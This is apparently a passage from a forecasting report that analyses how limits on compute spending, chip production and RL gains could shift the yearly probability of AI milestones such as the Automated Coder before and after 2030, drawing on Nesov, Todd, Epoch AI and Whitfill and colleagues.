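Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan saw the gap between checkable tasks and other skills still growing nine months after OpenAI's pretraining sped up. Better pretraining might have been expected to narrow it, because a base model learns from every kind of text, and Greenblatt had expected such broader gains from Mythos. Companies apply so much RL to checkable tasks that those skills may be improving faster than the rest. If so, the gap would narrow if gains from RL flattened, but only because progress on checkable tasks had slowed, and research judgement would be no closer to automation.

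## Why some forecasts put much of the probability before 2030

Larger base models, new kinds of RL and automated research all need computing power, and companies may struggle to keep increasing it at the recent pace after about 2028. If AI has not reached a milestone by then, further progress towards it would be slower. Some forecasters therefore expect the hazard rate, which is the chance of reaching the milestone in a given year if AI has not already reached it, to peak around the end of the decade and then fall.

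RL compute grew quickly by taking a larger share of training compute. The leading AI companies have also been using a growing share of the world's AI chips, and AI chips have been taking up a growing share of advanced chip production. None of these shares can exceed 100%. As each one approaches its limit, growth slows to the rate at which the larger total can grow, and eventually to the rate at which the world can build chip factories.

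### Nesov's funding limit

Vladimir Nesov made an early version of this argument in 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and Nesov expected the largest training system of 2026 to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones. That is a 160-fold increase in computing speed in four years, or 3.55x a year. A dollar buys only about 1.4x as much compute each year as the year before, so most of the growth has to come from higher spending. On this trend, the largest system would cost about $25 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov called the 2028 figure borderline plausible, but thought nobody would pay the 2030 one unless AI had become far more capable.

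If spending stopped growing, the largest system's compute would grow only 1.4x a year. Compute would have increased about 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until 2050. After a discussion with a reader who started from chip production instead of budgets, Nesov accepted a rate of about 1.55x a year, which would complete the second increase by 2045.

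Nesov also expected text to run short. The most compute-efficient large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, and they need several times as much text per active parameter as models that use all of them. A model trained on the $140 billion system might need 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest disclosed datasets held about 40 trillion. Repeating text five times does little harm, and repeating it up to 15 times still helps somewhat. A developer with 100 trillion tokens would have to repeat all of them 14 times.

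The third part of Nesov's argument was doubt about RL. In one experiment, RL-trained models did better than their base models when each got a few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggested that RL might mostly bring out abilities that pretraining had already created, in which case slower growth in pretraining would limit the gains from RL too. Nesov did not particularly expect this outcome but thought it too plausible to rule out. It looks much less likely now. Benjamin Todd notes in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, many open for decades. It is hard to believe that a base model would have found those proofs in a few hundred attempts.

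### What the 2026 plans imply

The funding limit has held up better. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) from July 2026, which matches Nesov's projection for the year. But no larger site was due until October 2027, and the largest planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the power of 3.7 million. If the largest site's computing power grew 3.55x a year from July 2026, it would equal about 7.4 million H100s by then.

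The plans imply growth of about 2.2x a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. This comparison probably exaggerates the slowdown, because companies can train one model across several sites and may still announce more sites. Nesov concluded in late 2025 that the 5-gigawatt training systems his trend required were unlikely by the end of 2028.

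Spending is still rising fast. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta put over $210 billion into capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion for the year, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Even that would slow growth to 35–39%, about half the steady 70% a year described in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

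The companies are also less able to absorb disappointing results than they were. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell to $62 billion over the latest 12 months from $209 billion a year earlier. In late October, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Slower growth in its search business was part of the reason. However, Microsoft's chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply, and Epoch AI concluded in a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

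### Longer projects and a limited supply of chips

In 2025 Epoch AI gave another reason to expect slower growth. Investors who are unsure of the returns will probably raise spending in steps and look at the results of each step before they pay for the next. The steps take longer as the projects get bigger:

| What the AI company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
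| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times therefore grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. If each step multiplies a company's compute by 2.2, its compute grows 2.2x a year when a step takes one year, but only 1.5x a year when it takes two. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute in 2025 at over $15 billion, growing 2.2x a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect might be only half as large. For example, xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when a project of that size normally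 takes one to two years.

OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But some of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x, their share will reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. For their compute to keep growing 4x a year after that, the whole industry would have to more than double its investment every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thought this feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

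AI's share of chip production has less room left to grow. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* put it at around 15% of factory capacity. Todd's article, updated in October 2026, puts it at around half of the most advanced capacity. The two figures may not cover exactly the same factories, but a share of one half can double only once more.

### Todd's case for AGI by 2030 or much later

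Todd combines these limits into a forecast for AGI, by which Todd means AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. All the main sources of progress seem set to continue until at least 2028. After that, growth in compute depends on new chip factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Even at maximum output, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, AI compute would grow by a little over 50% a year, whereas it now triples each year. Todd estimates that progress that now takes two years would then take three to five.

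Research staff are another limit. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and a few more tenfold increases would exhaust the supply of suitable people. If growth in compute and staff both slowed dramatically, two years' worth of progress might take five to seven years. Whether progress slows between 2028 and 2032 therefore depends on whether AI earns enough to pay for its own expansion and does enough research to make up for the shortage of staff.

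Todd also writes that RL now takes up most of training compute. If so, the extra growth from RL ends around 2026, and growth in total compute slows later, from about 2028.

Todd puts very roughly 40% on transformative AI within a few years, 30% on a slower path that arrives before 2036, and 30% on everything else, including decades of fairly normal life with much better tools. Todd adds that these figures can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. According to an earlier 80,000 Hours podcast essay, which describes the same window, AGI would still arrive eventually if the window passed, after a slower process of building more and better chips.

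Forecasters disagree about when the limits will start to matter. Dean's work for AI 2027 projected that AI compute would reach 435 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, and a later European scenario based on it assumes slower growth, mainly because of lithography. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that the trends in compute, investment and energy could continue until 2030. It named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for an earlier slowdown.

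### From compute growth to time horizons

These arguments leave open how much AI progress slows when compute does. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive an answer for METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, which is training compute, C, multiplied by an algorithmic factor, A:

Y = F(A × C)

Better algorithms come from experiments:

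A′ ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

This has the same form as Kwa's equation for software progress, with experiment compute, E, as the research input. β again sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run:

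growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Suppose that each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%. The growth of the horizon is then γ times the combined growth of A and C. If the company divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both kinds grow at the same rate, g, and the result is:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything multiplying g, the growth rate of compute, is constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year. With the paper's values of 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, ten times as much compute makes the horizon nearly eight times as long.

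The result depends on γ staying constant as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues inferred this from the steady growth of both horizons and compute up to 2025, and checked it on the open model families Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share training methods but differ in compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the top. But these models differ mainly in pretraining compute, so the check provides little evidence about RL.

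Whitfill and colleagues projected the horizon using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Under this projection, AI would be able to do one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. The delay grows to seven years at 80% reliability, because the 80% horizon is further behind and more of its growth must come after the slowdown begins.

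The projection started from the old seven-month doubling time, and horizons have grown faster since. If the 50% horizon were 16 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every four months, it would reach one month of work in early 2028. The slowdown would hardly have begun by then, so most of the four-year delay would disappear. The projected delays still matter for longer tasks and higher reliability.

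The model also excludes a software-only explosion by assumption. Experiment compute is its only input to research, so a million automated researchers would contribute nothing without extra chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the model as valid only until such an explosion begins. In an extension that includes researchers' labour, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, if the workforce keeps growing at OpenAI's recent 1.6x a year. By the same equation, the workforce would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to make up for a fall in compute growth from 4x to 2x a year. No company could hire that fast, but the number of automated researchers might well grow that fast for a while.

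### When RL and compute both slow

A flattening of RL gains would add to these delays by more than one might expect. Todd gives the best 80% horizon in September 2026 as three hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 9.4 more doublings. In the earlier illustration with two kinds of compute, the end of the RL catch-up lengthened the doubling time from 4 months to 6.5. Under the proportional rule, a fall in compute growth from 4x to 1.5x a year makes any doubling time 3.4 times as long. If RL flattens at the start of 2027 and compute slows at the start of 2029, the dates are:

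| What slows | 80% horizon reaches one working year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | October 2029 | |
| RL gains only | July 2031 | 21 months |
| Compute only | September 2031 | 23 months |
| Both | September 2037 | 95 months |

Weaker RL gains and slower compute growth together cause a delay more than twice the sum of the delays each causes alone. Weaker RL gains mean the horizon has grown less by 2029, so more doublings remain for the slow period, and each doubling also takes longer. A flattening of RL gains therefore matters most for milestones that AI would otherwise reach just before compute growth slows.

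The dates are rough because the example assumes that both changes happen abruptly, every doubling is equally hard, and AI never speeds up the research. The compute-only row also assumes that something else maintains the four-month pace after the RL catch-up ends.

Diminishing returns lengthen the delays further. Whitfill and colleagues tried a version in which γ falls as compute grows, based on the slight levelling off in their data. The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. They estimated the fall in γ from the same two model families, so it is not a measurement of RL, but diminishing returns to RL would also lengthen the delays.

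### Why progress might outlast the growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that progress slows as soon as compute growth does. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in May 2025, also expected compute growth to slow by around 2029, but guessed, with a question mark, that AI progress would slow two or three years after that. Progress would then slow in 2031 or 2032, and the yearly chance might peak after 2030. In the example above, if RL gains hold up, a two-year lag removes the whole delay from slower compute growth, because AI reaches the milestone before progress slows. If RL gains also flatten, the lag moves the date from September 2037 to November 2032. The length of the lag is therefore one of the most important numbers in the argument.

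One reason to expect a gradual slowdown is that the world's stock of chips keeps growing after spending levels off. Suppose the stock has just tripled in a year, spending then stays flat, and a dollar buys 30% more compute each year. If no chips wear out, the stock still grows 1.9x the next year, 1.6x the year after and 1.5x in the third. This is why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029.

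Better algorithms could also keep progress going. Greenblatt estimated that they were increasing effective compute by about 4.5x a year, compared with 3.5x from larger training runs. If algorithms kept improving at that rate while training runs stopped growing, effective compute would still grow at 55% of its old pace. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's fairly small training runs makes this more believable. But if, as Kaplan also wrote, companies need compute to find better algorithms, algorithmic progress should slow as growth in compute for experiments slows, as it does in the model.

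Revenue growth is the best argument that the funding limit can be overcome. Todd puts frontier AI revenue at about $100 billion a year and reports that it grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5x a year in the first nine months of 2026. Even at 3x a year, it would reach $10 trillion in a little over four years, which would make Nesov's $770 billion training system affordable. ASML could not immediately expand to match, but trillions of dollars in revenue would pay for many more chip factories and power plants. But serving the customers who bring in this revenue also takes chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, which could leave less compute for research.

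Revenue also links the two slowdowns. Companies pay more for AI when it can do more, so disappointing gains from RL in 2027 would make investors less willing to finance the data centres of 2029. The combined case in the table is therefore more likely than if the two slowdowns were independent. A new training method could prevent both, and Todd thinks at least one such method is likely by 2030, since they have recently appeared every year or two.

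### The yearly chance before and after 2030

Halstead's August 2026 odds for the Automated Coder (AC), 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, show what a falling yearly chance looks like. They assume no deliberate slowdown and leave a 40% chance that AC has not arrived by January 2030. Half of this is used up in the next five years. If the yearly chance, h, is constant over those five years, then:

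(1 − h)⁵ = 0.5, so h ≈ 13%

Over the roughly 3.4 years from August 2026 to January 2030, the chance that AC has not arrived falls from 100% to 40%. The same calculation gives a yearly chance of arrival of about 24%. By these figures, a year without AC is much less surprising in the early 2030s than in the late 2020s. If the yearly chance stayed at 24% after January 2030, the chance that AC had arrived by January 2035 would be 90%, not 80%.

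The raw percentages overstate how much the yearly chance of AC arriving falls after 2030. They average 18 points a year before 2030 and 4 points a year afterwards, but most of that drop would occur even if the chance stayed at 24% in each year that AC had not yet arrived, because AC can arrive only once and will probably have arrived by 2030.

A forecaster's yearly chance of AC can also fall without any expected slowdown in compute, because each year without AC is evidence that it is hard. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AC is fairly easy, with a 40% chance every year, or hard, with a 10% chance. The first year's chance is 25%. After five years without AC, the easy case has become unlikely, and the chance for the next year is below 14%, even with no change in the inputs. Halstead's figures probably reflect both this updating and an expected slowdown. The AI Futures Model projects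 slower growth in compute and staff, and its odds imply that the yearly chance falls from about 30% to just under 20%. Halstead lowered both figures to allow for what the model leaves out.

Todd's odds imply a gentler decline. If the fast scenario covers the period up to the end of 2029, 40% by then and 70% by the end of 2035 imply a chance of about 15% a year at first and 11% a year later. That drop is smaller than Todd's description of a decisive window suggests, but the odds are so rough that the difference may not mean much.

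The yearly chance of arrival can also peak early when the total chance before 2030 is low. Suppose a sceptic gives a milestone a 3% chance of arriving in 2026, 4% in 2027, 5% in 2028, 4% in 2029 and 2% in every later year, in each case assuming it hasn't arrived already. The yearly chance peaks in 2028, but the total before 2030 is only 15%, and the next 20 years add another 28 points. The sceptic can accept all of Nesov and Todd's claims about compute and still expect the milestone after 2030, if at all. Those claims are about how the probability is spread over time, while the total probability depends on how close AI already is to the milestone.

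If RL gains flattened, the early part of the curve would fall most. If the yearly chance of AC were proportional to the pace of progress, the 38% fall in the two-input illustration would cut Halstead's yearly chance from 24% to about 15%. The chance of AC by January 2030 would then fall from 60% to 42%. At 13% a year after that, the total would reach 71% by January 2035, so only half of the lost probability would return within five years. This probably overstates the effect today, because in November the forecasters moved their dates earlier.
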